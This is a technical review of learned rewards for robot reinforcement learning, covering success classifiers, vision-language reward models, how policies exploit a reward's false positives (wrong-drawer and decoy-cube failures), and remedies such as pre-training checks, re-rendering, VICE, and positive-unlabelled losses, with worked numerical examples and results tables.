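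A cube-stacking task tested predictions made in advance. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target, and the rule had to compare those two outcomes. In one arrangement, decoy stacks averaged a score of 0.67 and target stacks averaged 0.55. As predicted, training on Robometer raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. When the cubes were swapped, the prediction reversed, and training eliminated decoy stacks.

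### Checking and repairing a reward before training

A person can apply this rule using only the initial policy. They run the policy once on a set of test starts, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score every attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they can replace, training is likely to make them more common. In the drawer task, they can replace any other attempt, and their average score was 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. In the stacking task, they need to be compared with target stacks.

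The check gave the right answer in all nine of the *CRITICHACK* studies that trained the full policy, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, about a tenth or less of a training run. But the nine studies cover only two tasks. The check also requires knowing which wrong outcome to look for, and it cannot detect errors in states the initial policy never reaches.

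When the check predicts a problem, Jiaxuan Luo and colleagues correct the reward by changing the images it is computed from. After each simulated attempt, they return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, render the eight frames again and score them with the same Robometer. An attempt that pulled out the upper drawer then appears to have moved no drawer. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

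Training on this reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true completion signal. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, decoy stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back did not help.

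A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre. This cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because almost every successful attempt also nudged another drawer. The re-rendering repair needs no labels, but it requires training in a simulator that can reset objects one by one.

### A classifier trained for the task

Robometer and RoboReward follow language instructions and were not trained on a user's success images. The drawer results therefore show how optimisation exploits a visual reward, but they do not measure how often a classifier trained for one task would confuse the drawers. Jiaxuan Luo and colleagues trained such a classifier as a control, fitting a logistic model to features from the policy's own cameras and then freezing it. The training data were 384 simulated attempts, 91 of them successful, with labels from the simulator.

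The classifier gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.05, compared with 0.12 over all attempts, so the rule predicted that these failures would not become more common. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, after training from the second initial policy.

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Task-specific classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer's score times the classifier's | +15.5 | −0.6 |

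Adding Robometer to the classifier brought no clear benefit. A frozen classifier can therefore withstand optimisation that a much larger general model does not. But this classifier had unusually good training data. Three quarters of the attempts came from policies at earlier stages of the project, some of which the researchers had optimised against learned rewards, so the classifier had learned from the kind of failures that optimisation produces. Someone who photographs a finished task and a few obvious failures would not have such examples.

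### Errors in a goal distance

A distance to a fixed goal image is smallest when the current embedding equals the goal embedding, so no state can score better than an exact match. A classifier's logit has no such limit. For the classifier whose failure images all showed the mug about 10 centimetres to the right of the coaster's centre, the ideal logit is 50 for a mug at the centre and 250 for a mug 20 centimetres to the left, which is well away from the coaster. A squared distance measured on the mug's position would be 0 at the centre and 400 on the left, so it would rank the two positions correctly.

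The safeguard fails when different states have nearly the same embedding, as may happen with a mug on its coaster and a mug held just above it. Lin and colleagues tried to rule out false positives by giving a positive reward only if the current image matched the goal image exactly. Exact matches almost never occur on their own, so they often replaced recorded goals with images that the robot had reached, as in RIG. The method worked about as well as one given the true state, even for pushing a rope. But identical images guarantee identical states only if the camera shows everything that matters, and it did not for the gripper in 2017.

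A planner can also get more reward by matching irrelevant details of a goal image, such as the arm's position, than by doing the task. In the drawer task, however, a goal image might have helped because it records the whole scene. It would show the upper drawer in its original position, so pulling that drawer out would increase the distance to the goal. *CRITICHACK* did not test this, and the image would also have made the arm's position part of the goal.

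Planning with a world model adds errors in the predicted outcome. Suppose 9,000 plans are equally bad, and the model's errors in their costs are independent and follow a bell curve. The plan that looks best will have an error of nearly four standard deviations in its favour. This figure is only a rough guide because real searches generate related plans, but any search that picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost favours plans whose costs the model underestimates.

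*VLAW* (2026) measured how often a world model wrongly predicts success. After training on expert demonstrations, its model predicted success for 11 of 20 recorded interactions that had failed in reality. After further training on the policy's own attempts, including failures, it did so for only 1 of the 20. Even a perfect goal distance or classifier would have rewarded those false predictions. In one of Zhang and Li's tasks, where a simulated arm had to reach past a wall, at least one recorded action sequence succeeded in 26% of episodes, but the sequence with the lowest predicted distance never did.

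| Source of error | Success classifier | Distance to one goal image |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar states | May score higher than any real success | May score too well, but never better than an exact match |
| A difference the camera does not show | Exploitable | Exploitable |
| Nuisance features | Exploitable if they accompanied success in the training images | Exploitable whenever the embedding contains them |
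| The right action on the wrong object | Exploitable if the training failures do not cover it | Less likely if the goal image shows that object unmoved |
| Wrong predictions by a world model | Exploitable in planning | Exploitable in planning |

### What thresholds and ensembles can fix

Raising a classifier's threshold removes false positives that score lower than real successes. In the example with rare successes, a stricter threshold that accepted 80% of successes and 0.1% of failures would raise the share of real successes among accepted states from 8.7% to 44%. Xie and colleagues used a threshold because their classifier's probabilities were not always reliable, and chose its value on separate validation tasks. In *VLAW*, a threshold substantially reduced the number of imagined failures that the reward model accepted as successes.

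A threshold cannot help when failures score as high as successes. Liang and colleagues end an attempt once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In the restricted drawer experiments, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes. Moving the threshold to 0.5 or 0.7 did not correct the ranking. A threshold on a goal distance has the same limitation, since it cannot separate two states with the same embedding.

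A reward can also be so strict that it is never given. Gumbsch and colleagues use a vision-language model to judge success from an instruction, and reduce false positives by having a second model rewrite the instruction until the first judges a few demonstrations correctly. They score each instruction by the fraction of failures it rejects plus 0.01 times the fraction of successes it accepts. An instruction that leads the model to reject every attempt therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search seldom recovers from such an instruction, so they repeat it from different starting points and keep the best result. The rewritten instructions led to better policies than other rewards from vision-language models. However, all the failures used for scoring are unfinished parts of successful demonstrations, so the procedure does not test whether the reward rejects attempts on the wrong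 object.

An ensemble combines several classifiers, for instance by requiring all of them to accept a state. If three classifiers each accept 95% of successes and 1% of failures, and their errors are independent, all three will accept 86% of successes and one failure in a million. Classifiers trained on the same pictures are unlikely to make independent errors, because they all lack the same information. Even models with different training data can share an error. In the drawer task, RoboReward's average score was 0.95 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.79 overall. Averaging its scores with Robometer's lowers these to 0.78 and 0.56, so the combined reward would still fail the check before training.

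Another approach is to ignore the reward in unfamiliar states. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, trained a second classifier D to recognise states like those in the labelled data, and used the reward

r̂(s) = r(s) if D(s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

This removes many high scores that come from extrapolating far outside the training data, but it can also withhold reward from a new way of completing the task. It also doesn't protect against failures that look like the labelled successes, such as a mug that seems to be in the gripper but isn't.

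## Variational inverse control with events: the policy's own states as negatives

Thresholds and ensembles leave a classifier's training data unchanged. When the policy finds a failure that the data don't cover, such as a mug beside the coaster with the gripper hiding the gap, a person can instead add pictures of that failure and retrain the classifier. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) automated this process in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. Their method, VICE, labels every state that the policy visits as a failure and keeps retraining the classifier while the policy learns. These added failures are known as policy negatives. A person supplies only success examples and doesn't have to guess in advance how the policy might go wrong.

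### Success as an event

VICE grew out of a theory that describes tasks by events. At each step t, a variable eₜ is 1 if the event "the task is complete" occurs and 0 otherwise. The robot never observes eₜ and has only an estimate of its probability p(eₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ), given the current state sₜ and action aₜ. The reward is the logarithm of this probability. Conversely, any reward r that never exceeds 0 corresponds to an event with probability e^r, and subtracting a constant brings any reward with an upper limit into that range.

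The event probabilities don't specify when the event should happen. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for every bit of dirt it picks up can earn more by dumping the dirt and picking it up again, but it gains nothing from this if it has to keep the floor clean at every step. Fu and colleagues distinguish three ways to specify the timing, which they call queries. With the ALL query, the event should happen at every step, as in balancing or avoiding collisions. With the AT query, it should happen at one chosen step, such as the end of the attempt. With the ANY query, it should happen at least once.

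Let Q(sₜ, aₜ) be the logarithm of the probability of satisfying the query from step t onwards after taking action aₜ. Before the robot has chosen an action, the corresponding quantity is V(sₜ) = ln ∫ exp Q(sₜ, a) da, which adds up the probabilities for all actions. For the ALL query,

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = ln p(eₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) + ln E[exp V(sₜ₊₁)],

where E is the average over possible next states. For the ANY query,

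Q(sₜ, aₜ) = ln( p(eₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) + p(eₜ = 0 | sₜ, aₜ) E[exp V(sₜ₊₁)] ).

For a fixed sequence of states, let pₜ be the event probability at step t and Pₜ the probability that the sequence from step t onward satisfies the query. Under the ALL query, Pₜ = pₜPₜ₊₁, because the event has to happen at step t and at every later step. Under the ANY query, Pₜ = pₜ + (1 − pₜ)Pₜ₊₁, because the event can happen at step t or, if it doesn't, at a later step.

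Suppose an attempt has three steps. One policy stays near the goal, with an event probability of 0.6 at each step. Another passes through the goal, with event probabilities of 0.1, 0.95 and 0.1. For the second policy, the ANY query gives 0.1 from the last step, 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955 from the second, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.955 = 0.960 from the first.

| Behaviour | ALL | ANY | AT the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
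| Staying near the goal | 0.216 | 0.936 | 0.6 |
| Passing through the goal | 0.010 | 0.960 | 0.1 |

The ALL query strongly favours staying, while the ANY query slightly favours the policy that reaches the goal once with more certainty.

These calculations treat the uncertainty at each step as independent, which can mislead when the probabilities come from a classifier. If a robot waits for 100 steps in a state with an event probability of 0.05, the ANY query gives it a 99.4% chance of success. But if the 0.05 reflects uncertainty about a single unchanging scene, the chance is still 5% however long the robot waits.

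Fu and colleagues first tested the queries with event probabilities they wrote by hand, which decreased with distance from the goal. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot had to reach a goal position, and in Lobber, a simulated arm had to throw a block to a goal position. The table gives distances to the goal from five trials.

| Task and query | Average distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
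| HalfCheetah, ANY | 1.35 | 0.97 |
| HalfCheetah, ALL | 1.33 | 2.01 |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 8.95 | 5.41 |
| Lobber, ANY | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Lobber, ALL | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Lobber, random actions | 0.93 | 0.91 |

For the ALL query in HalfCheetah, the minimum distance (2.01) is larger than the average (1.33), which is impossible if both describe the same attempts. In Lobber, the ANY query brought the block 0.11 closer to the goal at its nearest point, as the theory predicts, but results varied by about 0.2 between trials, so the difference could be due to chance.

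### The training loop

For tasks where nobody can write the event probabilities by hand, VICE learns them from success examples. It uses a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes these examples from the states the policy visits.

1. A person supplies the success examples, and the algorithm starts with an untrained policy and discriminator.
2. The policy controls the robot for a while, and the algorithm records the states and actions.
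3. The algorithm labels all of these states as failures, including any real successes among them.
4. It trains the discriminator to separate them from the success examples.
5. It updates the policy, using the new event probabilities and the chosen query.
6. It returns to step 2.

This resembles what a careful engineer would do by hand, but it also follows from fitting a model to the success examples. Suppose the model gives each state and action a score f(s, a), and the density of successes is proportional to e^f. If Z is the total of e^f over all states and actions, then

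ln p(s, a | e = 1) = f(s, a) − ln Z.

Training aims to maximise the probability of the success examples under this model. The derivative of ln Z is the average derivative of f over samples drawn from the model. Each training step therefore raises the scores of the success examples and lowers the scores of states that currently have high probability under the model. Drawing such samples directly is impractical, but a policy trained to maximise the score tends to visit these states, so in this theory the policy negatives replace the model's own samples.

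The discriminator has the form

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where p(s, a) is e^f and π(a | s) is the probability density with which the policy chooses action a in state s. The algorithm knows π, so it only has to learn p. If p is 0.9 and π is 0.3, then D is 0.75. If the policy comes to prefer this action and π rises to 0.9, D falls to 0.5, although p has not changed.

The policy's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − ln π(a | s). The first term is the score, and the second is a bonus that is larger for actions the policy is less likely to take. Adding such a bonus is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and it discourages the policy from settling on one behaviour too early.

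At convergence, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's behaviour from the examples, and D is 0.5 everywhere. An ordinary discriminator would then be useless as a reward because it would score all states the same. In VICE, D = 0.5 means only that p equals π, so f can still differ between states and actions. Singh and colleagues, who extended VICE in 2019, write that f recovers the log-probability of success, ln p(e = 1 | s, a). According to an appendix by Fu and colleagues, the connection is only approximate. The formula for D accounts for how the policy chooses actions but not for how those actions change the mix of states it visits.

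### Generative adversarial networks and imitation

The idea of training a classifier against a system trained to fool it comes from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator to turn random numbers into images and a discriminator to distinguish those images from real ones. In VICE, the policy replaces the generator and the success examples replace the real images.

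"Generative Adversarial Nets" proved that the best discriminator for a given generator outputs p_data / (p_data + p_g), where p_data and p_g are the densities of an image among the real and the generated images. The best success classifier trained on equal numbers of successes and failures outputs the same ratio, with successes in place of real images and the policy's states, labeled as failures, in place of generated ones. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

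The generator and discriminator have to improve together. If the generator trains for too long against an outdated discriminator, it may produce only a few kinds of image, just as a policy may keep returning to one false positive. If the discriminator rejects everything with near certainty, the generator gets almost no indication of how to improve, just as a policy gets a flat reward when its classifier rejects every state.

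A robot's task is harder than an image generator's. A generator can be trained by computing how a small change in its weights would alter the discriminator's output. A policy has to learn this by trial and error, because its effect on the next camera image depends on the physical world. It also has to pass through unfinished states before it succeeds, so it cannot match the success examples at every step.

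VICE's discriminator comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine developed in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) to learn from complete expert demonstrations. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) describes VICE as AIRL applied to success examples.

The analysis of AIRL also shows what f can contain besides success. If f depends on the action, it converges to the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. The advantage depends on the surroundings. In a maze, it may favour turning left at a junction, which is bad advice once someone has moved the wall. A score for being at the exit would still be valid. AIRL therefore restricts the reward to a function g(s) of the state alone and adds a term that absorbs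 the rest:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state and h is a second learned function. If the true reward depends only on the state and actions have predictable results, g recovers that reward up to a constant, given certain conditions on the environment.

### Correcting a false positive

Suppose a policy has found a trap, a failed state that the classifier scores as a success. Of the policy's last 100 states, 60 were in the trap, 20 were real successes and 20 were elsewhere. The training set contains these 100 states as negatives and 100 success examples, all of the true success state, as positives. Leaving out the action term, the ideal score of each state is its number of success examples divided by its total number of images in the training set.

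| State | Success examples | Policy negatives | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| True success | 100 | 20 | 100/120 = 0.83 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The trap's ideal score after retraining is 0, even if it scored 0.95 before. The more often the policy exploits the trap, the more negative examples of it the classifier trains on. Real success has an ideal score of 1/1.2 = 0.83, which is below 1 only because the policy's 20 successes are labeled as failures.

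A policy can also find a new way to exploit the classifier after each correction. A classifier whose failures all showed a mug about 10 centimetres to the right of the coaster's centre had the ideal logit 50 − 10x, where x is the mug's position in centimetres. This logit keeps rising as the mug moves left, so suppose the policy pushes the mug to x = −20. If the algorithm then trains the classifier only on the newest failures, the ideal logit becomes 200 + 20x, which keeps rising to the right, and the policy will push the mug too far right.

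If the algorithm keeps both groups of failures in equal numbers, the score peaks at about −5 and falls on either side. The policy moves there, its new states are added to the failures, and the peak shifts to about 2.5 and then to −1.25. The error halves each time only because the classifier still has its old failures. The version published in 2018 trains on the latest round of states, whereas later versions also keep older ones.

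A neural network falls short of this ideal because it takes time to retrain. In one of the 2018 tasks, the policy collected 10,000 states per round, so it could receive thousands of false rewards from a new trap before the discriminator changed. In most of the 2019 simulations, the discriminator received ten small updates after every 1,000 steps.

A network also cannot adjust the score of each state separately. With the gripper in front, lowering the score of a mug beside the coaster may also lower the score of a mug on it. If the two images are identical, retraining cannot give them different scores. Suppose every success example shows the gripper in front. The shared image then accounts for all the examples and 80% of the policy's states, so both mug positions score 1/(1 + 0.8) = 0.56, and the policy can keep choosing whichever is easier.

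### The 2018 experiments

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks. In Maze, a point had to move through a small maze seen from above, and 1,000 success images specified the goal. In Ant, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a place 3 metres away, with 500 success states of joint angles and coordinates instead of images. In Pusher, an arm with seven joints had to push a cylinder to a goal position, with 10,000 success states that included images. The policy in Pusher also received the arm's joint angles and velocities.

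One comparison method trained a classifier once, using states from a random policy as the failure examples. Another trained the policy on the true reward, which was 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 outside it. The table shows the final distance to the goal, averaged over five runs.

| Task and query | Classifier trained once | VICE | True signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
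| Maze, ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant, ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant, ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher, ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the classifier trained once, the ant made almost no progress under the ALL query, and under the ANY query it ended farther from the goal than it had started. VICE brought it within about 0.6 metres of the goal. VICE also had a clear advantage in Pusher, because the results hardly varied between runs. In Maze the results varied a lot, so the gap between VICE and the fixed classifier could be due to chance.

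Training a fixed classifier on failures from a random policy is a weak test of fixed classifiers. HIL-SERL and *PAKT* use failures that people chose because they resembled successes, and their classifiers worked without retraining. The 2018 results show that random failures were not enough for Ant and Pusher, but they do not compare VICE with a carefully built fixed classifier.

VICE also beat the true signal in Ant and Pusher, although that signal contained no errors. The true signal gives no guidance before the first success, but the discriminator's score tends to rise earlier because a cylinder near its goal looks more like the success images than one far away. The negatives come from the policy's states, so as the policy gets closer to the goal, the discriminator has to separate success from closer failures, and the reward continues to favor further progress.

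In Pusher, VICE did about as well as a reward that the researchers had programmed from the true positions,

r = −0.2 ‖block − arm‖ − ‖block − goal‖,

which first draws the arm to the block and then the block to the goal. In Maze, where the true signal was easy enough to find, VICE had no such advantage and finished farther from the goal.

VICE's need for many success examples is a practical weakness. Only the Maze and Pusher tasks used images, and they needed 1,000 and 10,000 success states. Singh and colleagues later gave a figure of around 50,000 images for VICE, although elsewhere they write of "several thousand".

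### VICE on a real robot

The 2018 version used on-policy reinforcement learning, which collects a batch of experience, updates the policy with it and discards it. Ant and Pusher ran for 1,000 rounds of 10,000 steps, or 10 million steps. The Sawyer arm that pushed a mug onto a coaster took 6,200 steps in about 90 minutes. At that pace, 10 million steps would take about 100 days.

Singh and colleagues therefore built an off-policy version, which stores all experience in a replay buffer and reuses it many times. The discriminator's examples of failure also come from this buffer. Strictly, the algorithm should weight each stored state by how likely the current policy is to visit it, but the team left these weights out because earlier work on imitation had found them unnecessary. Drawing from the whole buffer also means that the training data still includes traps the policy has abandoned. Each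 time the algorithm reuses a stored movement, it recomputes the reward with the latest discriminator, so old visits to a trap also lose their reward.

The formula for D contains π(a | s), so every example needs an action, but a success image, such as a photograph of a mug on a coaster, comes without one. The algorithm therefore samples an action from the current policy, given the image. Singh and colleagues argue that this leads to the same final result as using real expert actions, since the policy's actions approach the expert's at convergence. The score f now depends only on the image and serves directly as the reward.

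They also smoothed the discriminator with a technique called mixup, which trains it on blends of two images and their labels:

s̃ = λsᵢ + (1 − λ)sⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

With λ = 0.7, mixup blends 70% of a success image with 30% of a failure image and labels the result 0.7. This encourages the classifier's output to rise gradually from failure to success, so the policy can be rewarded for partial progress. In simulation, mixup greatly improved door opening and ball pickup but slightly worsened pushing.

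With ten success images per task, off-policy VICE solved a simulated pushing task in all five runs, but some of its runs failed to open the door. The table shows success rates on the real arm, with ten trials and 80 success images per task.

| Task | Classifier trained once | Off-policy VICE |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% |

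VICE clearly helped with the cloth and the book, but not with the mug. Singh and colleagues attribute VICE's need for many examples to overfitting, because the discriminator memorises the few success images and gives other successes low scores. Adding a few dozen human labels during training raised the success rate to 100% on all three tasks.

### Errors that the loop leaves in place

VICE corrects a false positive only after the policy has reached it. For example, if the classifier labels an image of a mug on the floor as a success, the robot has to knock the mug off the table before training can correct the error. Errors in states that the policy never visits remain, so the trained classifier may be unsafe to use as the reward for a new policy that visits those states.

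The reward between failure and success can also increase in the wrong direction. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *MURAL* that VICE got stuck in a simulated maze because its reward favoured straight-line closeness to the exit, as a plain goal distance does. In other cases, the classifier formed a sharp boundary around the success examples and gave almost no guidance outside it.

Their alternative scores a state by fitting the classifier twice, once with that state labelled as a success and once with it labelled as a failure, and comparing how well each label fits. If every state has its own separate score, the result is

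(G + 1) / (N + G + 2),

where G is the number of success examples showing the state and N is the number of times the policy has visited it. For the trap, this gives 1/62 = 0.016, and for the true success 101/122 = 0.83, almost the same as before. A state that nobody has seen gets 0.5, which encourages the policy to try it, and the score falls if the visits turn up no resemblance to success. To save time, MURAL approximates the two fits with single training steps from a shared starting point. It learned more efficiently than VICE on seven simulated tasks, though from exact states or positions instead of images.

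Even with perfect training, VICE treats resemblance to the examples as success. Eysenbach and colleagues show that examples alone cannot determine how likely a state is to be a success, because they don't reveal how often the person was in that state without succeeding. VICE assumes that the person and the robot visit states equally often. But a person tidying up may mostly use the shelf at eye level, while a small robot mostly reaches the one near the floor. Suppose 80% of the success examples show the high shelf and 20% the low one, and the robot spends 5% of its time at the high shelf and 40% at the low one. A perfectly trained classifier would score the high shelf 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05) = 0.94 and the low one 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33, even if both are equally acceptable.

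One alternative to VICE doesn't use a separate reward. It trains a classifier to predict whether an action will lead to success later, and part of the training target for each step comes from the classifier's prediction for the next step. Estimates therefore spread backwards from success along routes the robot has taken, and depend less on which states look alike. With 200 success examples per task, the method outperformed VICE on all seven simulated manipulation tasks with exact states. On two of them, hammering a nail and picking objects from a bin, none of the earlier methods made any progress. When given images instead of exact states, it solved two reaching tasks and made progress on clearing an object from a table, but like VICE, it struggled with harder tasks.

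### Later use

Recent robot systems such as HIL-SERL and *PAKT* keep the success classifier but drop the adversarial loop. SERL includes VICE as an option, but Luo and colleagues used ordinary classifiers for the image tasks they reported. The survey *Physical AI* still lists VICE among the ways to build a reward. None of these sources compares VICE with an ordinary classifier on the same robot task.

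The loop survives in methods that use it to speed up learning when another signal already identifies success. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a discriminator on whole attempts, with successful attempts as positives and failed ones as negatives. Both sets grow during training. The reward is

r = r_out + λ · clip(ln(D / (1 − D))),

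where r_out is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, λ sets the weight of the discriminator, and the clip limits how far its term can go in either direction. A movement towards the mug can thus earn a reward long before the mug reaches the coaster, provided that such movements have been more common in successful attempts. In deterministic environments, they prove that a policy maximising this reward also maximises r_out when the discriminator's ratio comes from exact counts.

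On a real WidowX arm, the method reached more than 80% success at picking and placing an object, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. With r_out alone, the policy did not improve at the first two tasks. In simulation, a version that kept its original positives fixed, as VICE does, did worse than the full method when the starting policy already succeeded some of the time. When training began from 200 demonstrations and a policy that never succeeded, a fixed-positive method that received no success signal did as well as the full method. The gain on the real arm required a person to report when each attempt succeeded, which VICE does not need.

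## When successful states are labelled as failures

VICE labels every state the policy visits as a failure, even when the robot has completed the task. Early in training this hardly matters, because the policy almost never succeeds. As the policy improves, more of its successes enter the training data with the wrong label.

Suppose every success example shows the mug on the coaster, and a fraction u of the policy's states do too. If training uses equal numbers of images from the two sets, the ideal score for a mug on the coaster is 1/(1 + u).

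| Share of the policy's states that are successes | Ideal score of a success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

This decline does little harm by itself. States that appear in no success example still have an ideal score of 0, so successful states still score highest. But with a fixed threshold of 0.85, a mug on the coaster would stop earning reward once successes made up more than about 18% of the policy's states.

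### Telling two successes apart

The table applies to a classifier that cannot distinguish the person's successes from the policy's, but real camera images always differ in some way. If the person took the example photographs with a lamp on and the robot practises in daylight, a classifier can separate the photographs from the robot's images perfectly by their lighting. It then gives a mug on the coaster in daylight the same score as a mug on the floor, so a policy that has learned the task receives no more reward for succeeding than for failing.

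Using such nuisance features reduces the classifier's loss more as the policy gets better. If 1% of the policy's states are successes, a classifier that looks only at the mug can bring the cross-entropy, added over the two sets, down to 0.06. If all of them are successes, it can only reach 1.39. Using the lighting would remove almost all of this loss in either case, so it would reduce the loss about 25 times as much when all the states are successes as when 1% are.

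Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much harm the wrong labels do. They used generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a discriminator much as VICE does but uses complete demonstrations as positive examples. Their agent moved through a simulated grid world, saw the 7 by 7 cells in front of it and followed instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". The discriminator took the instruction and the whole attempt as input, and the agent received its reward at the end of the attempt.

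To diagnose the problem, the researchers used the simulator's success check to remove successful attempts from the discriminator's failure examples. The agent never received the check's result as a reward, so the comparison isolates the effect of the labels. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows results for a remedy that needs no success check.

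| Task | Demonstrations | All attempts labelled as failures | Successes removed | Swapped instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | about 2,000 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| Go to an object | 125,000 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Pick up an object | about 5,500 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Pick up an object | 354,000 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Put one object next to another | about 3,900 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |
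| Put one object next to another | 250,000 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.3 |

Removing the wrong labels helped most when demonstrations were scarce, which fits the explanation that the discriminator memorises peculiarities of its positive examples. With hundreds of thousands of demonstrations, the wrong labels lowered the success rate by only a few percentage points. The problem also occurred with a single fixed instruction, to go to a red ball, where removing the wrongly labelled successes raised the success rate from 78.5% to 99.7% with the smallest set of demonstrations. Camera images are much more complex than a grid world and contain more irrelevant details for a classifier to use, so there is little reason to expect the problem to be milder on a robot.

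The remedy in the last column keeps the attempt and changes the instruction. If the agent was told to go to the yellow key, the algorithm pairs its attempt with a different instruction, such as "pick up a box", and labels the pair as a failure. This label is almost always right, whether or not the agent reached the key. RoboReward and Robometer get some of their failure examples this way.

A discriminator trained on swapped instructions can still make errors, because it is never trained on the agent's attempts with their real instructions. Żołna and colleagues therefore added a second discriminator that distinguishes finished demonstrations from unfinished ones. With the smallest set for the first task, this raised success from 90.3% to 98.9%. A robot with only one task has no other instructions to swap in, so someone would have to invent related tasks and collect examples of them.

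### Treating the policy's states as a mixture

Xu and Denil keep a single task and change the loss. They treat the policy's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Statisticians call this positive-unlabelled learning, because the only labelled examples are positive.

Write S for the success examples, U for the policy's states and η for the share of successes in U. Let R₁ be the average cross-entropy of a set when all its states are labelled as successes, and R₀ the average when all are labelled as failures. If 30 of 100 policy states are successes, then R₀(U) is made up of 30% loss on successes, which should not be there, and 70% loss on real failures. Nobody knows which 30 states to remove, but the success examples should resemble them, so 0.3 × R₀(S) estimates their contribution. Subtracting it leaves the loss on the real failures. The full loss is

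L = η R₁(S) + max(−β, R₀(U) − η R₀(S)),

where β is a small tolerance, set to 0 in most of the experiments. (The paper also writes this loss out with logarithms, but that version appears to swap S and U inside the maximum.)

The example with 100 states shows why the maximum is needed. One classifier outputs 0.9 for every success and 0.1 for every failure. A second classifier has learned to recognise the lamp and outputs 0.9 for the person's examples but 0.1 for all 100 policy states, including the 30 successes.

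| Quantity | Correct classifier | Lamp detector |
|---|---|---|
| R₀(U) | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 × R₀(S) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Difference | 0.07 | −0.59 |
| Ordinary loss, R₁(S) + R₀(U) | 0.87 | 0.21 |

Ordinary training selects the lamp detector because its loss is lower. For the correct classifier, the difference of 0.07 equals the loss on the 70 real failures, 0.7 × 0.105. For the lamp detector, the difference is negative, which is impossible for a real average loss, so a negative value indicates that the classifier is separating the person's successes from the policy's.

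With β = 0, the maximum replaces −0.59 by 0, so making the lamp detector even more confident brings no gain. But its total loss would still be 0.03, lower than the correct classifier's 0.11, so the training algorithm does more than clip the difference. When the difference falls below the limit, the algorithm adjusts the network to raise it again, for instance by giving the policy's states higher scores.

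### Guessing the share of successes

The share of successes among the policy's states, η, has to be guessed because those states have no labels, and the true share, u, changes during training. If η is lower than u and the classifier cannot tell the policy's successes from the examples, the ideal score for a success is η/u. With η fixed at 0.5, this score is 0.83 when 60% of the policy's states are successes and 0.5 when all of them are. The correction therefore weakens as the policy nears perfect success, unless older failures in the stored data keep u down.

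Xu and Denil tried several values of η for each task and chose one fixed value. For imitation they used 0.25 for a simulated walking figure, 0.5 for lifting a toy banana with a simulated arm and 0.7 for stacking one cube on another. In the lifting task, the discriminator classified nearly everything as failure when η was low and nearly everything as success when it was high. Choosing η this way requires an independent measure of how well each trained policy does, which is easy to get in a simulator but hard to get for a new task on a real robot.

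The discriminators received images from two cameras, at 64 by 64 pixels each in the arm tasks, while the policies received exact positions. Xu and Denil supplied 50 demonstrations for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking, and ran each method five times. All methods learned to walk. In lifting, the new loss brought the policy close to the expert's performance. The policy learned faster than with GAIL and reached a higher final level, even though GAIL used random crops, colour changes and other image distortions meant to prevent memorising. In stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The new loss did much better but still fell short of the best possible performance.

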